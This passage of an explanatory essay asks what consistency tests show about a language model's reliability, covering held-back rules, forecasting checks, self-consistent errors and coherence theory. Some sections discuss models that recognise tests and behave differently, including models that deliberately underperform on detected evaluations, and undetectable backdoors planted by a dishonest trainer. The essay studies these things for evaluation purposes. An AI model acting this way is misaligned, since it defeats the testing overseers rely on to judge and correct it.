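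The tester has to hold back rules as well as questions, because training on a rule tends to improve a model's answers to new questions under the same rule. The held-back rules should preferably differ in kind from those the developer used. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of rules matters by comparing answers to a question with answers to reformulations of it, such as turning "if A then B" into "if not B then not A". GPT-5.4-mini did 26.3 percentage points worse on its weakest logical reformulation than on a simple change to the passive voice. With its reasoning mode on, the larger GPT-5.4 was consistent in 86.6% of question families. Leaving out a single category, reasoning about quantifiers such as "all" and "some", raised the figure to 97.7%, so a tester who hadn't thought of quantifiers would have missed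 most of the model's inconsistencies.

A held-back check loses its value once the developer trains on its results. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028, which will stay useful for measuring models only while nobody trains on them. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test collections under controlled access. Paleka and colleagues suggest continually generating new checks, with an adversary that searches for checks the model is likely to fail. They also suggest picking rules at random for each question, which would make it harder for a model to fit any one rule during training.

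### A model that recognises the test

A model may be able to tell that somebody is testing it and behave differently, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A search that found no inconsistencies would then be evidence of how the model behaves in tests, but not of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Kaur argues that more testing cannot solve this problem. Suppose a model that recognises a test adopts one policy for the whole of it, such as reasoning at length before every answer. Everything the tester observes then depends on that policy. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, the observations cannot carry more information about the model than the policy does, however many tests and methods the tester combines. Kaur adds that this does not prove how tight the limits on testing are.

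A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that an inconsistent model would recognise the test and answer all of it consistently. If the model does not recognise the test, its violation rate is p. The probability that an inconsistent model passes n independent tests is then

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − p)^n

With a violation rate of 1 in 100, 520 clean tests would favour consistency by about 186 to 1 if recognition were impossible. With the 20% chance of recognition, they favour it by only 4.9 to 1, and more tests can't raise that above 5 to 1. A tester who starts at even odds therefore can't get the probability of inconsistency below about 17% without changing the method. The same is true of a blind spot that every campaign shares, which can only be fixed by changing the method.

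Kaur also notes that if the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, the detection rate measured on positive controls is too high. If a search finds violations in 90% of controls, but the model has a 20% chance of recognising the search and passing, the real detection probability is 72%. A clean result then favours the absence of violations by 3.6 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

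Consistency tests provide good evidence that a model's consistency can depend on how it approaches a question. The negation instructions cut GPT-4's strong negation violations by almost three-quarters without changing the model. Switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency in the reformulation tests from 60.3% to 85.4%, although it did not improve GPT-5.4's overall score. If a model reasoned more during tests than in ordinary use, a search could make it look much more consistent than it is.

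In both cases, though, the experimenters made the change, so neither result shows that a model becomes more consistent on its own because it has recognised a test. The behaviour Kaur cites is also different, since those models deliberately do *worse* on tests they detect. Evidence that models hide an ability does not establish that they take extra care when tested, because the two require different policies.

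Consistency tests can be harder to spot than requests for dangerous instructions, because a forecasting question can look ordinary. Testers compare the answers to related questions, and if they ask each one in a separate conversation, the model never sees the comparison. Some questions would still look strange, such as whether women will make up "less than or equal to half" of the Senate. Paleka and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant the events in 2,000 possible combinations were to each other, and kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. They did this to avoid combinations such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given Sri Lanka's rice production in 2040.

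A tester could go further and use questions that real users have already asked. If one user asked whether Argentina would win the World Cup and another asked whether it would survive the group stage, the tester can compare the model's two answers. The model could not have detected a test, because none was under way when it answered. Such pairs may be rare, and the tester would need access to users' questions, but the result would apply directly to ordinary use.

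A tester can also apply a consistency rule to test recognition by asking the same question with and without signs of a test, such as a marking scheme, and checking that the answers agree. Irpan and colleagues' training similarly compares a plain prompt with one that contains an irrelevant cue. Different answers would show that signs of a test affect the model. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they don't, because the model may have taken both versions for a test.

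### When there are too many combinations to search

Suppose three candidates are standing for one office, and a model gives each of them a 45% chance of winning. Any two of these forecasts are compatible because they add up to 90%, but all three add up to 135%, which is impossible. A search that compares two answers at a time would find nothing wrong, however long it ran. A list of 100 questions contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five, so a tester soon has to choose which groups to compare.

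Even with a single simple rule, finding a violation can be hard. Fluri and colleagues write that it is hard to prove a model consistent for most rules, such as the rule that small changes to an input should not change a classifier's answer. Checking that a classifier always follows this rule is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that no known method always solves quickly. But once a violation is found, anyone can confirm it by running the model on the inputs concerned.

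In a common type of neural network, each unit either switches off or passes a signal on. If we fix which units are off, the network becomes a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether that formula breaks the rule. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations, which is about a billion for 30 units and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Some methods can rule out many combinations at once, so the actual work may be far smaller.

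NP-hardness describes the worst case, so the violations in a particular trained model may still be easy to find. Simple random sampling found hundreds in Leela, for example. But NP-hardness does mean that we shouldn't expect one method to determine quickly, for every model, whether it has violations. Fluri and colleagues add that a search with unlimited time could eventually find any inconsistency that is quick to verify, though testers have limited time in practice.

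### Flaws that no efficient search can find

The strongest result of this kind concerns flaws planted on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a customer, such as a bank that wants to automate loan decisions, who pays an outside company to train a classifier. A *backdoor* is a hidden flaw that lets whoever holds a secret key change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

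Their first theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. It shows that a dishonest trainer can then add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree, even by querying both as often as an efficient algorithm allows. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

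Suppose the original classifier always gives the same answer to nearly identical inputs. The altered one breaks this rule near *every* input, because the holder of the key can always find a slight change that flips the answer. If an efficient search found such a pair of inputs, the two classifiers would have to disagree on at least one of them. Comparing their answers would then reveal the disagreement, but the theorem rules out finding one efficiently. The search therefore has practically no chance of detecting the inconsistency, and its clean result has a likelihood ratio of practically 1.

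The low violation rate is still accurate for ordinary use, because the inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare among ordinary ones, or random testing would find them. But violations do exist, and a tester who has the key can produce them even when random testing finds none.

Finding one violation would not help much either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone who can request altered versions of any inputs they choose still cannot work out how to alter a new input, so a tester who learned of a few violations this way could not use them to find the rest.

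The second set of theorems shows that looking inside the model can also fail to reveal a backdoor. For two ways of training simple models, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor, even with the complete model and its training data. One of these methods trains networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs rely on further assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. They do not cover the way developers train language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to other popular training methods.

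### How much the theorems matter for ordinary models

In ordinary training, nobody tries to hide violations. The theorems show that a dishonest trainer *can* produce a model whose flaws no efficient search will find, but they don't show that honest training tends to produce one. Nobody planted the violations in Leela and KataGo, and researchers found them with a moderate amount of compute. This is encouraging but biased evidence, because researchers can report only the violations they find.

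The weight the theorems deserve therefore depends on who trained the model. Suppose a tester gives a 50% probability to no violations, 49% to ordinary violations and 1% to an undetectable backdoor. He then runs a search that would certainly find any ordinary violation, and it finds nothing. The probability of no violations rises to about 98%, but the probability of a backdoor also doubles, to about 2%. He cannot lower that 2% by searching more, only by learning more about the people who trained the model or how they trained it.

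Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The trainer could prove to the customer that it ran an agreed procedure correctly, with random numbers it did not choose. This takes considerably more computing than the training, and works only if the customer already knows which procedure to ask for. The customer could instead train the model a little further to try to destroy the backdoor, but the backdoors in the first theorem can survive this. A third defence adds random noise to each input before the model processes it. This can neutralize a backdoor if the customer knows a limit on how much the altered inputs differ from ordinary ones, but is unreliable otherwise.

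Access to the internals of a model that nobody has sabotaged can strengthen a search or mislead the tester, as the experiments with human rights judgments and chess models showed. No result so far lets a tester conclude from a large language model's internals that the model obeys a consistency rule everywhere.

For small enough problems, it is possible to prove whether a model is consistent. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, then made each suspect's record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model went from denying bail to granting it when the record was worse. Fluri and colleagues attribute this fairly low number to the small set of facts in each record. With so few facts, a tester could try every combination. For example, 60 ages, two sexes, two grades of charge and 21 possible numbers of earlier crimes make only 5,040 records. If the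 model is deterministic, running it on all of them and comparing the answers would prove whether it ever denies bail for one record and grants it for a worse one.

For larger problems, ruling out inconsistencies requires a mathematical proof about the model itself. Sometimes a programmer can make this proof possible by design, as with a chess engine that turns every position round before evaluating it. Otherwise, finding a proof is NP-hard, so the work may grow exponentially with the size of the network. If a trainer can also plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who can inspect the model's internals, no efficient method can certify all unaltered models as free of such flaws, because it would fail to certify the altered ones and so reveal them.

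A proof also requires an exact rule, such as "these two images differ by at most this much" or "these two positions are mirror images." "These two questions mean the same thing" is not exact enough to be stated formally, so no one can prove that a language model answers paraphrases consistently. A tester can define a narrower rule, such as one that covers a fixed list of rewordings, but a proof for that list would not show how the model responds to other wordings.

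## If the model is coherent, does that make it reliable?

A model that never contradicts itself can still be wrong, because false answers can be consistent with each other, just as true ones are. A tester can infer correctness from coherence only with evidence that coherent answers tend to be correct in practice, or with an argument that false answers would be unlikely to cohere.

### What a violation proves about error

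Suppose a model gives an event the probability a and its negation the probability b, and these sum to 1 + d. The correct probabilities, p and 1 − p, sum to 1, so the model's two errors add up to

(a − p) + (b − (1 − p)) = d

If a model's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to d more or less than 100%, at least one of them is off by d/2 or more. For example, if a model gives an event 70% and its negation 50%, one of the two forecasts is off by at least 10 percentage points. The same bound holds when a model gives an event a probability d higher than that of something the event implies. If exactly one of k alternatives must happen and their probabilities add up to d more or less than 100%, at least one is off by d/k or more.

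If the probabilities sum to exactly one, d is zero and so is the bound. The model could have given 90% to an event with a correct probability of 10%, as long as it gave the negation 10%.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, derives similar bounds for calibration. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among the events it gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Kato uses only a model's answers, not the outcomes, to calculate the smallest calibration error the model could have. This bound ranged from 0.029 to 0.194 across the seven combinations of model and data set that passed a pilot test. Kato interprets a bound of zero as "not refuted". A positive bound doesn't show which answer is wrong. No matter how many related questions the tester adds, the answer he cares about might be well calibrated and all the error might be in the others.

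Kato also shows that a forecaster can be inconsistent every day and still be calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster gives rain a probability of 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, but always gives "no rain" 50%. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, although the two probabilities add up to 1.5 on rainy days and 0.5 on dry days, which is 0.5 away from 1 every day. The bound of d/2 still holds, because every 50% forecast is 0.5 away from that day's outcome. But an auditor would be wrong to report the average violation as a calibration error.

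### A forecaster that knows nothing

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*,

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Testers average it over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. By comparison, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that someone who always gives the correct base rate b scores b(1 − b) on average. For events that happen 5% of the time, this is 0.0475, so the constant forecaster does five times worse than a person who knows only that such events are rare.

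A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 0.5 passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It also satisfies Bayes' rule, since both sides equal 0.5 × 0.5. On these checks it does better than GPT-4, which strongly violated all three.

A tester can detect a model that answers 50% to every question by asking about a certainty, such as whether a coin will either land heads or not land heads. The model also gives three candidates for one office 50% each, for a total of 150%. It fails the check on conditional probabilities and two others used by Paleka and colleagues. One compares the probability that three events all happen, which the model puts at 50%, with the product of the first event's probability, the second's given the first, and the third's given both, which is 12.5%. The other compares the probability of "P or Q", again 50%, with the sum of the probabilities of P and "Q without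 P", which is 100%.

Even with more checks, coherent forecasts can still be wrong. For example, a forecaster might be certain of one detailed story about the future, giving 100% to everything in the story and 0% to everything else. Since the story could have happened, these answers can satisfy every valid rule. If the story is right about half the questions, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 earned by the constant forecaster, which always answers 50%.

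A model can also become more accurate while its calibration gets worse. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, asked two models to sort users' requests into specific categories, either directly or by way of broader ones. On one data set, going through the broader categories improved the accuracy of a model called Laya by 9.2 percentage points but raised its calibration error from 0.046 to 0.124. Joy concludes that testers should measure accuracy, calibration and coherence separately.

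### Do more consistent forecasters forecast better?

These examples show what is possible, but real models might still tend to be more accurate when they are more consistent. Paleka and colleagues tested this with 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. All the answers were known by late August 2024 but came too late to be in the models' training data. The forecasters used eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and nearly all of them answered 500 sets of related questions for each of ten consistency checks. The researchers left out forecasters with Brier scores above 0.25, because including such weak ones would have unfairly favoured their hypothesis.

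The table shows the correlation, across forecasters, between the average size of the violations and the Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation, with larger violations accompanying worse forecasts, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The second column shows whether a forecaster could pass each check by always answering 50%, based on the check's definition.

| Check | Does always answering 50% pass? | Website questions | News questions |
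|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability of two events | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probabilities of three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Limits on "P and Q" | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "P or Q" plus "P and Q" equals P plus Q | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
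| Expected evidence | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Limits on "P or Q" | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. Negation, the simplest check, predicted it fairly well on the website questions, but on the news questions the forecasters with smaller negation violations tended to be slightly less accurate. On the news questions, the three checks that the constant forecaster fails had an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.03 for the seven it passes. On the website questions, the averages were 0.63 and 0.41. This pattern makes sense if a forecaster can satisfy the easier checks without knowing much, though ten checks are too few to establish that.

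The figures also depend on how the researchers measured a violation. With a second measure, based on standard deviations instead of a trader's profit, the overall correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66. The correlation for expected evidence on the website questions rose from 0.20 to 0.77.

Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested a limited selection of forecasters. Even with a dozen independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, and forecasters that share a language model are not independent. General ability may explain much of the link between consistency and accuracy, because better models tend to do better on both. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so consistency was only slightly more informative about forecasting accuracy than exam results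 were.

There seems to be no direct replication with newer forecasters, and the related evidence is mixed. *Martingale Score* (He and Shirado, 2025) covers a different requirement of rationality, which is that a forecaster's probability should already allow for what further thought is likely to reveal, so nobody should be able to predict from it whether the forecaster will raise or lower it. He and Shirado measured how far language models break this rule as they reason, and found that the measure predicted accuracy in fields with known answers. By contrast, Paleka and colleagues cite an earlier study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Fluri and colleagues concluded that consistency in chess does not necessarily correlate with standard measures of performance.

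A correlation between consistency and accuracy across forecasters can help a tester choose between two models, but it does not show whether a particular answer is right or whether making a model more consistent would make it more accurate.

### Removing inconsistencies without removing errors

To find out whether consistency *causes* accuracy, researchers have to change one and see what happens to the other. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its Brier score did not reliably improve. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of revising GPT-5.1's forecasts, including using the small language model they had trained for the purpose. The table shows the changes from the original forecasts, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

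| Method | Brier score | Violations on negation and sets of alternatives | Violations on ladders of implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that satisfies all the rules | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
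| Trained model without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |

Of the two methods that removed every violation, one raised accuracy and the other lowered it. Removing the reward for consistency left many more violations but did not significantly change accuracy. Hiding GPT-5.1's reasoning from the trained model barely changed its consistency but made it much less accurate. The reasoning helped the model choose which of two conflicting forecasts to rely on, which can't be determined from the rules alone.

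Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to set both to 45%. If the correct probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

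If the forecasts for an event and its negation miss summing to one by d, moving each by d/2 to correct the sum reduces their combined squared error by d²/2, whichever way the event turns out. But the improvement can be entirely on the question that doesn't matter to the user. GPT-5.1 had a worse Brier score on the negated questions (0.176) than on the originals (0.152). Based on the average size of its violations, correcting only the negation pairs would have given both sets a score of about 0.152, improving the negated forecasts but leaving the originals' score about the same.

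### Errors that a model repeats

An answer that a model always repeats can still be wrong, although if the model gives a different answer every time someone asks the same question, most of its answers must be wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated mistakes, which they call *self-consistent errors*, in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the model's most likely answer to a factual question and sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they counted a self-consistent error.

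In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

Agreement is less informative for better models when a larger share of their errors are self-consistent. Suppose a weak model gets 30% of questions wrong, with answers that vary on 20% and stay the same on 10%. A stronger model gets 15% wrong, with answers that vary on 5% and stay the same on 10%, and both models always repeat their correct answers. When the weak model gives the same answer 16 times, the chance that it is wrong falls from 30% to 12.5%. For the stronger model, it falls only from 15% to 10.5%.

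Tan and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the meanings of sampled answers vary. They scored it by the probability that a random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can do worse than guessing because the samples always agree on a self-consistent error but sometimes vary on a correct answer.

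The pattern may differ on harder questions, where Hägele and colleagues found that the erratic share of the error did not fall with model size. Asking the same question again is also the weakest consistency test. A model that always says Sydney is the capital of Australia might contradict itself when asked which city the Australian parliament meets in. But if its answers to every related question fit the same false belief, comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

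### Is coherence a sign of truth?

Philosophers have long debated whether the coherence of a set of beliefs is a reason to think them true. The strongest case for this involves witnesses. Suppose one of ten suspects committed a crime, and each is equally likely to be guilty. A poor witness names the right suspect 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one such witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty is 40%. If a second, independent witness also names Smith, it is

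(0.1 × 0.4²) / (0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.067²) = 80%

A third witness raises it to 96%. Two unreliable witnesses who agree can therefore make a strong case, because they would rarely pick the same innocent person by chance.

The result depends on how independent and how reliable the witnesses are. If the second witness just repeats what the first said, the probability stays at 40%. If both name suspects at random, it stays at 10% even when they agree.

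Even when sources are independent and partly reliable, there may be no general rule that more coherent information is more likely to be true. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann distinguish three things that affect whether we should believe a set of reports: how reliable the sources are, how well the reports fit what we already believe, and how well they fit one another. They prove that no ranking of sets by coherence can guarantee, for sets of every size, that a more coherent set deserves more confidence when everything else is equal.

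A calculation shows how such a ranking can fail. Consider two sets of three statements, each with a 10% prior probability that all three are true. In the first set, the only other possibility is that exactly one is true (90%). In the second, either exactly two are true (20%) or none is (70%). An independent source reports each statement, and is x times as likely to do so if the statement is false as if it is true. If a_i is the prior probability that exactly i of the three statements are false, the probability that all three are true, given the reports, is

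a_0 / (a_0 + a_1x + a_2x² + a_3x³)

With fairly reliable sources (x = 0.1), the first set has a 92% probability of being true and the second 83%. With weak sources (x = 0.5), the probabilities are 31% for the first and 35% for the second. A ranking based only on how the statements are related puts the sets in the same order in both cases, so it cannot always favour the set more likely to be true.

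In 2005 the philosopher Erik Olsson published another impossibility result with a different proof. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2007) reports that both results are explicitly meant to cover every definition of coherence, and suggests several ways defenders of coherence could escape them. Other critics object that the results depend on how the proofs model independent witnesses. If the results hold, the second witness can still strengthen the case against Smith, but coherence does not have this effect for every set of statements and sources.

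### Many answers from one model

A model's answers to related questions are more like the testimony of one witness than of several. They all come from one network trained on the same data, so a false belief can affect every answer. Asking each question in a separate conversation stops the model from copying its earlier answers, but doesn't remove the false belief.

Even a little copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. In the example with ten suspects, suppose the second witness has a 10% chance of simply repeating the first and otherwise judges independently. If both name Smith, the probability that he is guilty is then 66%, instead of 80%. With a 50% chance of copying, it falls to 47%, only a little more than one witness alone would justify.

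Some of a model's errors vary independently from run to run, which is probably why averaging ten of GPT-5.1's forecasts improved its Brier score by 6.6%. But averaging cannot remove an error that all ten runs share.

Answers from *different* models can provide better evidence. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference between models to improve a detector that looks for signs of error in a model's internal state. On science questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered, the detector's score rose from 0.83 to 0.88 when it also used the Llama model's internal state as that model read the answers. But the 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models, and models trained on more similar data may share more mistakes.

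A model can also be coherent for reasons other than knowledge. A judge who refused bail to everyone, for example, would be consistent. Simple rules were probably enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo's bail decisions fairly consistent, but Fluri and colleagues point out that the decisions were not necessarily legally correct.

Paleka and colleagues argue that passing a *variety* of checks should be difficult without a consistent picture of the world. If so, a model that passes them is probably not just guessing or answering 50% every time, but its picture of the world may still be wrong. Suppose an accurate model would certainly pass a set of checks and an inaccurate one would pass 60% of the time. Passing would then multiply the odds that a model is accurate by only about 1.7. To estimate how often inaccurate models actually pass, a tester needs questions with known answers to identify which models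 are inaccurate.

The tester also needs known answers because agreement between witnesses supports what they say only if they are somewhat reliable, and agreement alone cannot show that they are. Leela's wins are evidence of its reliability. For a model that forecasts events in 2035, the evidence has to come from its earlier forecasts on similar questions, and the tester has to judge whether success on those will carry over to the new ones.
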